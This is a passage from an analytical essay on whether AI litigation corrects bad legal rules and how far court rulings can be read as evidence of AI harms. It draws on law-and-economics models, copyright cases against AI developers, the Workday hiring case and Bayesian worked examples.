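An early ruling like *Zeran* does lasting damage only if it was wrong and later courts leave it in place. Since the 1970s, some scholars of law and economics have argued that bad rules tend not to last, because they provoke lawsuits that eventually lead courts to replace them. If they are right, it matters much less that the first AI cases were unrepresentative or that some lawyers argued them badly.

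### The case for self-correction

The economist Paul Rubin argued in *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* (1977) that judges could arrive at efficient rules without trying to, because of how litigants behave. Common law is the body of rules that judges develop by deciding cases, and economists call a rule inefficient if it leaves people with losses that someone could have prevented more cheaply.

Suppose courts have held that chatbot companies are not liable for bad medical advice. Each year one company's advice costs a health insurer $30 million in hospital bills, and the company could prevent all of it for $10 million. The insurer sues, and both sides think there is an even chance that the court will change the rule. Counting only one year's effects, the insurer expects to gain $15 million from a ruling and the company expects to lose $5 million. Unless the lawsuit would cost them more than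 $10 million together, the company won't pay enough for the insurer to drop the case. They go to judgment, and eventually a court changes the rule.

Now the company is liable and spends the $10 million on prevention. It would like the old rule back, but the insurer would lose three times what the company would gain. At the same odds, the insurer would pay up to $15 million to avoid a ruling and the company would accept as little as $5 million, so they settle and the better rule stays in place.

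George Priest, who later helped build the selection model, reached a similar conclusion in *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules* (1977) without assuming that the parties care about precedent. A bad rule leads to more injuries or costlier ones, which bring more disputes. Because more money is at stake, the parties settle a smaller share of them. Courts therefore get more chances to reconsider bad rules than good ones, so good rules accumulate even if judges choose at random.

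As an invented example, suppose that someone challenges a bad rule in 20 percent of years and a good rule in 5 percent, and that a judge who hears a challenge is equally likely to choose either rule. In any year, a bad rule has a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a good one, and a good rule has a 2.5 percent chance of being replaced by a bad one. In the long run, the good rule is in force 80 percent of the time. The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

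| Assumption | Good rule in force, long run | Chance that a bad rule has given way to a good one after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Judges toss a coin | 80% | 59% |
| Judges prefer the bad rule four times in five | 50% | 28% |
| People challenge the bad rule in 5% of years and the good rule in 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Judges change the rule in only one challenge in ten | 80% | 18% |

The last line is closest to how American courts treat precedent. Litigation is still more likely to produce the good rule in the long run, but the bad rule would probably apply to a person injured in the first ten years.

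### Where the argument can fail

Rubin said that the result depends on both sides having a lasting stake in the rule. Suppose Keller, instead of the insurer, sued for $1 million with the same even chance of changing the law. If she won, the company would have to pay her and spend $10 million on prevention, so it would offer up to $5.5 million to avoid a ruling. She would gain nothing from the rule after her own case, so she would accept about $500,000. They would settle, and no court would reconsider the bad rule. Rubin concluded that when only one side has a lasting stake, the law moves towards that side's interests whether or not the result is efficient. Galanter had predicted much the same for repeat players. The states suing OpenAI and the law firms with dozens of chatbot clients have longer-lasting interests than Keller, so chatbot cases may partly meet Rubin's condition.

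Gillian Hadfield raised a different problem in *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992). A rule changes how people behave and therefore which disputes arise. If courts made companies pay for every piece of bad medical advice, most companies might stop their chatbots answering medical questions. Nobody could sue over useful advice they never received, and judges would see only the harm done by the few companies that carried on. A rule that protects companies keeps different evidence out of court, because lawyers turn away clients who would lose under it. Either way, even a judge trying to find the best rule would be learning from a skewed sample. When a bad rule discourages the suits that might overturn it, as in the table's third line, litigation can make the law worse.

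Judges' own preferences matter too. Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer's *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007) models appeals judges who have policy preferences. When these judges dislike a precedent, they distinguish it rather than overrule it, which takes some effort, by making the result depend on a fact that the earlier court ignored. This lets a judge pull the law in the direction she prefers, but it also brings another relevant fact into the law. Because judges differ in their preferences, the biases tend to cancel out while the extra precision remains, so the law improves on average. A particular rule can still end up worse than before, and the biases are less likely to cancel out if most judges lean the same way.

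### When courts follow one another

Correction also requires judges to think for themselves about a question that others have already decided. In a precedential cascade, they follow earlier rulings instead, so each new ruling adds to the apparent agreement without adding independent judgment. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the economic models behind this idea, in which people choose one after another.

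Their simplest model applies easily to courts. Suppose several appeals courts decide in turn whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. Each studies the question and reaches a view that has a 70 percent chance of being right. Each can see the earlier rulings but not the reasoning behind them, and follows its own view if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first two courts rule for the company. Since the second would have ruled the other way if its own view had differed, the two rulings reveal two separate opinions in the company's favour. The third court's own reading favours the plaintiff, but with two equally reliable opinions against its own, it calculates a 70 percent chance that the first two courts are right and rules for the company. The fourth court learns nothing from that ruling, because the third would have made it whatever its own view, so the fourth is in the same position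 and follows too. Only a court more than about 85 percent sure of its own reading would rule for the plaintiff.

The first two courts are both right 49 percent of the time and both wrong 9 percent of the time. If they disagree, their rulings cancel out and the process starts again. The courts therefore settle on the wrong rule 9 times out of 58, or about 16 percent of the time. If 21 courts instead voted independently, the majority would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time.

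Eric Talley argued in *Precedential Cascades* (1999) that the conditions for such cascades are restrictive and that real ones are probably rare. His most important reason is that judges publish opinions. A later court can read why earlier courts ruled as they did, and can give little weight to a decision that depended on a weak argument or an odd fact. Similarly, in the model by Bikhchandani and his co-authors, people would eventually settle on the right answer if they could see one another's private information as well as their choices.

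In *Stampede to Judgment* (1999), Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum described how cascades can occur among appeals courts. Each court in their model has private information about how the Supreme Court would read the law, and also sees what other appeals courts have decided. As decisions accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their own information, so they can end up agreeing on a mistaken rule. The Supreme Court is most likely to take up a question when appeals courts disagree about it, so it may be least likely to review a mistake they share.

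It is hard to tell a cascade from genuine agreement. Many courts followed *Zeran*, but at least one, the California Supreme Court, explained why it found the ruling's reasoning sound. Published opinions are also a weaker safeguard when the problem is missing evidence, because judges can expose bad reasoning in one another's opinions but can't learn from them what a plaintiff never put in the record.

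### Did later plaintiffs fix *Kadrey*?

Copyright should be one of the easier areas for later cases to correct, because both sides have lasting stakes. Publishers and record companies own thousands of works, and AI companies will keep training models. Judge Chhabria also specified what the *Kadrey* authors lacked and wrote that plaintiffs with better evidence of market effects "will often win" such cases, in a passage quoted by Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025). The day after the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) called the ruling a roadmap but said it was unclear whether authors could use it yet.

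The next plaintiffs did use the dilution theory that the *Kadrey* authors barely mentioned. Its largest test is a group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) describes the plaintiffs, who include *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and a proposed class of book authors. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, which represented the authors in *Kadrey*, also works for the book class, so some of the lawyers who lost the earlier case have a chance to apply its lesson.

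By November 2026 outside groups had filed 56 briefs with Stein, which Kang thinks is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. Of these, 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 supported the defendants and 8 supported neither, and at least 44 discussed dilution. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that, as the models improved, writers of genre fiction would worry more about the company "substituting for them on Amazon". A brief is not evidence, but if the remark is in the record, it helps with one of the gaps Chhabria identified, whether a particular company's model could compete with human authors, though it doesn't show how many sales anyone lost.

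Fame may also weaken the book class's claims, as it did the *Kadrey* plaintiffs'. The class's members include George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, and Chhabria thought dilution would harm such well-known writers least. A class could include many lesser-known authors with stronger claims, but Stein had not certified the book class when Kang wrote in November.

OpenAI's supporters reply that the theory is wrong even if the evidence is good. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues in its brief that if readers choose AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton*, copyright law gives its author no right to keep those books off the market. Kang's own organisation, Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that a rule made for AI would spread beyond AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar case on 3 December in *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026).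 The warning deserves weight because, if Stein accepted dilution, a later court might have to decide whether a human author who learned her trade from other people's novels has also diluted their market. Chhabria's point about scale would give that court a way to limit the rule.

In March 2026, the music publishers suing Anthropic asked Judge Eumi Lee, of the same California district as Chhabria and Alsup, to rule that the company had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). If the publishers can prove that Claude reproduced their lyrics, they will have the kind of evidence that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs could not find. Anthropic replied the next month that training on lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics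 Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

Lee has not simply copied either of her colleagues. At a daylong hearing in the autumn, she seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics written by an AI could be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*), which a judge in a cascade would not need.

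Judges show some sign of agreement on a different question, whether training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that has defended OpenAI, saw a judicial consensus forming that it is (*AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026)). That consensus then consisted mainly of Alsup and Chhabria. They disagreed about dilution, so neither is likely to have agreed with the other out of deference. Two independent opinions are better evidence than ten that copy the first, but two is still a small number.

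### The response to *Ross*

By early December 2026, no court outside the Third Circuit appears to have followed, limited or rejected the *Ross* ruling. This is weak evidence of how other courts will treat it, because the ruling was only about nine weeks old and the publishers and Anthropic had filed their main motions months earlier. In Copyright Alliance (2026), an October brief in the OpenAI litigation, the copyright owners' group argues that there is a thriving market in training licences and that the defendants are wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.

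Hadfield's objection could apply to AI licensing. AI companies have bought licences while the law was uncertain, partly to avoid being sued. If appeals courts had held in 2023 that training was always fair use, companies would have had less reason to buy licences, and later plaintiffs would have had less evidence of a licensing market to lose.

A judge who wants to avoid *Ross* has easy ways to do it. She can point out that the system was not generative, or that Ross competed directly with the owner of the material. Either distinction would make the law more precise, as Gennaioli and Shleifer predict, and neither would require her to call the Third Circuit wrong. A judge who wants to follow it can say that copying to build a substitute is unfair whatever the technology. These are the positions in the main cases:

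| Case | Ruling on training | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Not fair use, for a non-generative system that competed with the owner | Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear it |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Fair use, with dilution rejected as a matter of law | Settled, so no appeal |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Fair use on the evidence, though dilution might have won | No early appeal, and a trial on other issues was planned as of July |
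| OpenAI litigation | None yet | Motions for summary judgment before Judge Stein |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic | None yet | Motions argued before Judge Lee |

In a July summary of the cases, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributed the *Kadrey* result to poor lawyering. The summary also shows that correction is slow, because the *Kadrey* plaintiffs normally have to wait until the rest of their case ends before they can appeal, and nobody can now appeal *Bartz*. In *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), Cleary Gottlieb expected motions during the year that could end suits against Google, Stability AI and Nvidia. Those motions would give the dilution theory several more chances to reach a judge, provided the defendants don't settle first.

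The record so far partly supports the optimistic argument. Lawyers noticed the gap in *Kadrey* and raised the missing theory in a bigger case within about sixteen months. But courts have not yet corrected anything. Copyright owners are also unusually well placed to try again, whereas smokers, who lost for forty years, had no comparable organisation for most of that time.

### What a legislature can do

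Congress doesn't have to wait for a suitable dispute to change a rule, and it has already overridden judges on fair use once. In 1987 the federal appeals court in New York blocked a biography of J.D. Salinger that quoted and closely paraphrased his unpublished letters, and wrote that unpublished works are normally completely protected against copying. Historians and publishers complained that the ruling made it risky to quote letters and diaries at all. The same court softened its position in 1991, when it let a biographer of Richard Wright use small amounts of his unpublished writing. In 1992 Congress added a sentence to the fair use statute providing that a work's unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use.

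Later cases had begun to correct the rule, but the 1991 decision bound only courts in one region and rested on the facts of one biographer's case. The statute covered the whole country. Congress could also hear from people who would never have appeared in court, such as a historian who had cut the letters from her book to avoid a lawsuit. On AI training, Congress could set a fee for each work or require companies to disclose what they copied, whereas a judge deciding fair use can rule only on the copying at issue in the case.

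But legislators hear from some people more than others. Cigarette makers helped write the 1965 labelling law that they later used against smokers. AI companies and publishers have lobbyists, and Keller does not. Congress also left much to the courts in 1992, since judges still had to weigh all four fair use factors in each dispute over unpublished letters, using whatever evidence the lawyers in that case had gathered.

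## Whether court rulings are reliable evidence about AI harms

Congress can act on AI without waiting for a lawsuit, but legislators may see little reason to if courts have found little wrong. Investors and AI companies can reason the same way. They would all be assuming that if AI systems cause serious harm, courts will eventually say so. Cigarettes give reason to doubt this, since the first ordinary lung cancer verdict to survive appeal came 32 years after the Surgeon General's report.

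Before a court can publicly find that a product harms people, six things have to happen:

- victims notice the injury and trace it to the product
- judges accept it as an injury the law covers
- someone can afford to sue
- the case reaches judgment, instead of ending in a settlement or arbitration
- the judgment depends on whether the product did harm
- the public can find out the result

Suppose that for some harmful product each of these six steps has an independent 60 percent chance of happening. The chance that all six happen is just under 5 percent. For that chance to reach 80 percent, each step would need a chance of more than 96 percent. Having many victims makes some steps more likely, since only one victim has to trace the injury to its cause. It doesn't help with others, because once the highest court has held that the law doesn't cover an injury, nobody can sue over it.

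### Where AI cases stop

Two Black homeowners are suing the insurer State Farm, which uses almost two dozen automated tools to route claims and flag possible fraud. Each homeowner knew that their own claim had been slow but not how long other people's claims took, so they rely on a survey for comparison. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that the survey found Black policyholders were 39 percent more likely to have to submit extra paperwork.

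Some plaintiffs trace an injury to an AI system and still lose because of other legal requirements. *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) reports that a radio host who sued OpenAI over a false accusation of embezzlement lost partly because the man who received the statement knew that ChatGPT had made it up and never repeated it. The judge also relied on OpenAI's warnings about accuracy. The result is sensible in a libel suit, but it is almost no evidence of how often ChatGPT invents accusations or how many people believe them.

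Keller's lawyer could not pay for a long fight over evidence, and even a rich plaintiff can find evidence hard to get. OpenAI gave *The New York Times* two virtual machines to search its training data for the newspaper's articles. The newspaper said it had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and results on one machine disappeared. Each side blamed the other. The newspaper and other publishers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny the copying article by article, and OpenAI objected that this came to nearly 500 million requests. OpenAI will now search for web addresses and six-word sequences from the articles, which could miss paraphrases and copies on other sites.

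A judge may want a plaintiff to show why she needs to examine a system, which she can't do without examining it. Cen and colleagues call the general problem the privatization of proof. In the cases they studied, when judges ordered disclosure and it revealed clear flaws, the company often settled. Those cases were a selection, so they don't show how common such settlements are overall. But a company has the strongest reason to settle just after the other side has seen the worst evidence, and these settlements keep some of the clearest cases of harm from reaching judgment.

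Courts may also decide cases on grounds other than harm. Patients' families are suing UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict, which they say overruled doctors and cut off care that patients needed after leaving hospital. Their contract claims survived because the insurer's policies promised that doctors would make such decisions. If the families win, a court will have found that the company broke this promise, which is possible even if the algorithm's predictions were good. A January 2026 class action against Eightfold AI, which makes hiring software, depends even less on how well the software works. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, so it had to follow the disclosure and consent rules in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Ryan and his co-authors point out that under this theory even an unbiased tool could lead to liability.

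### What the AI docket contains

Several researchers have counted the cases that reach a judge, and their counts suggest that these cases don't resemble the harms that AI causes. Those obstacles are probably more common for some kinds of harm than for others.

*Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) describes AI on Trial, a dataset of 500 decisions by courts and administrative bodies in 39 countries and other jurisdictions. It includes only cases in which AI played a significant part. The largest group, with 92 cases, concerns the legal profession, such as lawyers who file documents written by chatbots. Intellectual property follows with 56, then governments' use of AI, for example in visa decisions, with 49. Cases about the legal profession rose from three in 2021 to 32 in 2024.

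For the United States, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined 559 federal court opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI was central to the dispute. Another 342 opinions remain after leaving out the 217 that concern AI as a tool in the court process:

| Subject | Opinions | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
| Consumer protection, including misleading investors | 86 | 25% |
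| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 11% |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 | 6% |
| Competition | 18 | 5% |

The count of 38 opinions on harmful conduct overstates how many involve physical or psychological injury, because it includes a dispute between two businesses over unpaid use of an AI service. Yu and colleagues searched only federal opinions that used the words "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. They would have missed opinions that used "algorithm" instead, and they could not have found the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, which are in a California state court. One lawsuit can also produce several opinions.

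Trackers of newly filed suits are more current and still put copyright first. In August 2026, Ryan and his co-authors called copyright the largest category by number and by money at stake, and AI product liability the fastest-emerging. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) counted 42 new AI suits from April to June, 35 percent more than in the previous quarter. Appellate decisions cover fewer areas of law. By September 2025, federal appeals courts had issued AI opinions in seven areas, according to Bloomberg Government, and employment discrimination was not among them.

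Copyright disputes clear the six hurdles unusually well, though copyright owners probably don't suffer the most from AI. A publisher knows which works it owns. The law treats copying as an injury and allows damages of up to $150,000 per registered work without proof of loss, which is enough to attract good lawyers. Someone wrongly flagged by a fraud detector has none of these advantages.

Courts have recorded fake citations, which chatbots invent and careless lawyers file, more thoroughly than any other kind of AI failure. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a researcher's count of 712 decisions worldwide about such citations, about 90 percent of them from that year. By October 2026 the same database listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026). These errors are well documented because they happen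 in front of a judge. The opposing lawyers or the judge's clerks look for the case and can't find it, nobody has to prove an injury, and the judge writes about the error in public. Chatbots presumably invent facts for doctors and accountants too, but those mistakes don't happen in front of a judge.

### Harm that only statistics can show

*Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case on AI and hiring, concerns a harm that no victim can detect alone. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Employers use Workday's software to receive and sort job applications. Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and was rejected every time. His main theory is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone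 intended it.

A hypothetical example shows why he needs other applicants. Suppose 10,000 people over 40 and 10,000 equally qualified younger people apply for jobs. Fair software would put forward 20 percent of each group, but this software puts forward only 16 percent of the older group, so 400 older applicants miss out on an interview because of their age. Since the software rejected 8,400 older applicants, each of them has less than a 5 percent chance of being among the 400, and none could prove alone that age was more likely than not the reason. Across the whole group, the gap is more than seven times the size that chance would typically produce, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. But at one employer with 100 applicants from each group, a gap of four percentage points would be smaller than the typical chance variation of about five.

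Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this reasoning for an early stage of the case in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join a collective action, which resembles a class action except that people have to opt in. She wrote that evidence about the whole group can show whether the software disadvantages older people. Workday had speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but she held that widespread discrimination is no reason to keep people from hearing about the suit. She also refused to demand more proof from Mobley just because the parties had already exchanged some evidence, reasoning that a company could then win early by withholding the evidence that mattered.

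More than 15,000 people have since joined the case against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Judge Lin to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, that two different companies built the three features in question, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the discovery data doesn't include applicants' ages.

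Those are Workday's claims, and Lin won't hear argument on them until March 2027. If the point about ages is right, Mobley's side still can't do the calculation in the example nearly four years after he sued. Some of Workday's points are strong, because pooling applicants makes sense only if the same software treated them in the same way. Workday makes a weaker point when it says that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that didn't. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so applicants whose chance of an interview had fallen from 20 to 16 percent would report much the same experience. Only a comparison of selection rates would reveal the difference.

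The case could also end on a point of law. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), the Seventh Circuit held that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not outside job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin has ruled the other way, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agrees with the Seventh, the age claim will fail whatever effect the software has on older applicants. If Lin breaks up the group, most of the 15,000 will probably give up, because few would sue alone over a job they might not have got. Either way, people who see the headline could easily conclude that a court had cleared the software.

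### Harm that has not happened

Mobley at least has victims to gather, whereas a catastrophe that AI might cause in future has none yet. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asks whether anyone could sue beforehand, given that executives at leading AI companies warn of an existential threat. Lawyers say "Not So Fast", according to the headline.

An ordinary citizen who sued in federal court over the risk of an AI catastrophe would probably lack standing, because a threatened injury has to be imminent and experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Negligence law would be a second obstacle, because it normally compensates people for injuries they have suffered, not for risk alone.

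Other people could sue AI companies, but mostly over something other than the risk of a catastrophe. Investors can claim that a company misled them about its risks and seek to recover their losses on its shares. State attorneys general don't need an injury of their own, and Iowa's suit against OpenAI already includes a claim about testing autonomous agents. The advocacy groups suing five AI companies in San Francisco cite the staff time they diverted to the problem as their injury. A judge could decide any of these cases without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. After a catastrophe, many people could sue, but no company could pay them all.

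### How much silence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much to infer when courts have not ruled against a product. The new odds that the product is harmful are the old odds multiplied by the chance of seeing no such ruling if the product is harmful, divided by the chance of seeing none if it is harmless.

Suppose there are 200 AI products, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. Within ten years, courts give judgment against 5 percent of the harmful ones, which is roughly what happens if a case must pass six steps with a 60 percent chance at each. They also mistakenly give judgment against 1 percent of the harmless ones. Five harmful products and one harmless one then have a judgment against them, while 95 harmful and 99 harmless ones do not. Ten years without a judgment therefore lowers the chance that a product is harmful only from 50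 percent to 49 percent.

If courts instead caught 80 percent of harmful products, only 20 of the 119 products with no judgment would be harmful, so the lack of a judgment would lower the chance of harm to 17 percent. The table also includes the same calculation for someone who initially thinks harm is unlikely.

| Products that courts rule against within ten years | Chance of harm at the start | After ten years without a judgment | After a judgment |
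|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of harmful, 1% of harmless | 50% | 49% | 83% |
| 80% of harmful, 1% of harmless | 50% | 17% | 99% |
| 5% of harmful, 1% of harmless | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| 80% of harmful, 1% of harmless | 10% | 2% | 90% |

If courts rarely catch harmful products, the absence of rulings against a product is almost no evidence that it is safe. A ruling against it is still strong evidence of harm, because courts rarely condemn harmless products. People who cite the lack of rulings against AI companies as reassurance are assuming that courts catch closer to 80 percent of harmful products than 5 percent. For discrimination that only statistics can reveal, the share may be below 5 percent. Before a catastrophe happens, a dangerous system and a safe one are equally unlikely to lose in court over it, so the absence of rulings is no evidence about that risk.

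The lack of judgments against AI products is also weak evidence that they are safe, because ChatGPT appeared only four years ago. Even if courts will catch 80 percent of harmful products within ten years, and judgments arrive at a steady pace, courts would have caught only 32 percent by now. Four years without a judgment would then lower the chance that a product is harmful from 50 percent to about 40 percent. The true drop would probably be smaller, since cases take years to reach judgment and fewer would have finished by now.

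How often courts rule against harmless products matters as much as how often they rule against harmful ones, because juries sometimes get causation wrong. In 1991 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million after finding that Dow Corning's silicone breast implants had caused her immune disease, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict. Thousands more women sued, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1995. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reviewed the research and found no good evidence that implants cause such diseases, though they do often rupture or harden. If courts ruled against 5 percent of harmless products and 5 percent of harmful ones, a ruling against a product would be no evidence about whether it was harmful.

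In the example, every product is either harmful or harmless. In practice a chatbot may help most of its users and badly hurt a few, so a judgment for one injured user is weak evidence of how many users were hurt.

### What each event in a lawsuit shows

People who follow AI lawsuits usually hear about events well short of a final judgment, and those are evidence of different things:

| Event | What it is good evidence of | What it leaves open |
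|---|---|---|
| Filing | Someone blames the product and thinks a suit worthwhile | Whether the allegations are true |
| Plaintiff survives a motion to dismiss | The alleged facts would break the law if true | Whether they are true, since the judge has heard no evidence |
| Summary judgment for the company | The plaintiff's record was too thin on at least one point she had to prove, or the law was against her | Whether better evidence exists, and whether the product hurts others |
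| Verdict for the plaintiff | Jurors who heard both sides thought it more likely than not that the company was legally responsible for her injury | How many others it has hurt |
| Verdict for the company | Jurors were not persuaded on at least one point | Which point, since they may have accepted the harm and blamed the user |
| Settlement | The company preferred paying to continuing | Whether it feared the facts, the publicity or the legal costs |
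| Appellate ruling | How the law applies to the facts in the record | Whether the record is typical or complete |

Appeals court rulings matter more for the law than any other court outcome, but they are often weak evidence about harm. The judges hear no witnesses, and if the appeal is from a dismissal, they have only the plaintiff's allegations. A jury verdict binds no other court, but it may be the best evidence of harm of any court outcome, because both sides have had the chance to test the evidence. Commentators tend to treat verdicts as more important for the law and appeals rulings as better evidence of harm.

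Settlements are the hardest outcomes to interpret. Suppose a company pays small sums to end half of the suits over its harmful products and 40 percent of the suits over its harmless ones, because paying is cheaper than fighting. Someone who began at even odds that a product was harmful should raise the chance to only 56 percent after learning of such a payment. If the company also pays far more than the cost of a trial in 20 percent of suits over harmful products and 2 percent of the others, a payment of that size should raise the chance to 91 percent. The amount is therefore the most informative part of a settlement, but the parties usually keep it secret.

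### Facts and deterrence without a ruling

The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that lawsuits can reveal harm even if no court rules on it. Regulators often depend on what companies choose to tell them, and companies have little reason to look for dangers they would then have to report. Plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and they profit from finding evidence of harm. The tobacco files support her argument, since the Food and Drug Administration relied on a document that the Cipollones' lawyers had obtained.

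One disclosure order can expose a flaw in an automated system and make the next order easier to get. In 2016, a New York federal judge ordered the release of the source code for FST, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a sample. An audit of the code found that the program left out some of the less informative data, which its published description did not mention. According to Cen and her co-authors, researchers later showed that this could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Five years after the release, a New Jersey appeals court gave another defendant access to the code of a competing program, TrueAllele, partly because of what the audit had revealed.

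Judges don't often issue such orders. Cen and her co-authors found 24 proceedings in which a party asked for TrueAllele's code, and judges refused in 21. A California court that ruled the opposite way from New Jersey's relied on published studies of the program's accuracy. The program's developer had written six of the seven studies considered in the New Jersey case. Wagner's argument is strongest once a case reaches discovery, but the harms that are hardest to see seldom get that far. What lawyers find in discovery may also stay confidential.

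Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that liability can make AI safer without many rulings. A company that expects a 5 percent chance of losing $2 billion should be willing to spend up to $100 million to eliminate that risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he tries to extend this to disasters too large for any company to pay for. He proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of catastrophe, to cover the risk the company imposed on others.

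Suppose an AI system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The average cost to the world is $100 million, but the company ignores it because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid. Suppose the system also has a 1 percent chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, whose victim can sue. Under Weil's proposal, a court could then award $10 billion in punitive damages, so the company would face an average cost of $100 million and have reason to make the system safer. This answers the objection that nobody can sue in time, but a judge or jury would have to estimate a probability on which experts can't agree. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a $10 billion award would normally need a victim with more than $1 billion in losses. The proposal would therefore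 probably require legislation or a change of mind by the justices.

Deterrence may already be working on a smaller scale. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors before any jury had heard a case against it, although lawsuits were not the only pressure on the company. If fear of liability makes products safer, there are few rulings partly because fewer people are harmed. But nobody can tell from the lack of rulings alone how much of it comes from safer products and how much from injured people who never sued.

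### Incident databases and regulators

Because court records miss so much, researchers also use incident databases, which collect reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. Yu and colleagues compared the court opinions they studied with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up about 15 percent of the incidents, compared with 6 percent of the opinions in the table (and 4 percent of all 559). Failures and safety problems made up 26 percent of incidents, and disinformation and surveillance on a large scale made up another 8.5 percent. Neither category has a clear counterpart among the court opinions.

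Health care has a similar gap. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (2025) examines harm to patients from AI tools. Its search covered 195 entries from a health litigation tracker and 171 from *DAIL*, the GW Ethical Tech Initiative's database, which follows AI suits from the first complaint. Only 12 entries about lawsuits met the study's criteria.

But an incident database isn't a neutral sample either. Journalists write about famous companies and striking stories, so a deepfake of a politician is much more likely to be included than a scheduling program that cuts a few nurses' hours. The two lists also define harm differently. Intellectual property is the largest subject among the opinions that Yu and colleagues studied, while the nearest category in the incident database has two entries out of nearly a thousand. The incidents therefore can't show how much courts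 neglect discrimination, but they do show that discrimination happens, or that reporters think it does, more often than the court opinions suggest.

Regulators can investigate without waiting for an injured person to sue, and can demand documents from a whole industry. But they also choose their cases, and politics affects the choice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, filed a brief supporting Mobley, but it had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Yu and colleagues, however, count its suit against the tutoring company iTutorGroup as one about AI-assisted recruiting, so the claim depends on what counts as AI. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, Bloomberg Government's *Workday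 AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. Disparate impact is the legal theory best suited to finding unintended bias in software. A drop in federal cases after that date would therefore be evidence of the order's effect rather than of any change in hiring software.

States can fill some of the gap, but companies can sue states too. Colorado passed a law requiring developers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. After xAI challenged it in 2026 and the federal Justice Department moved to join the challenge, Colorado agreed to suspend enforcement. Its legislators then turned to a narrower bill based on notice and disclosure.

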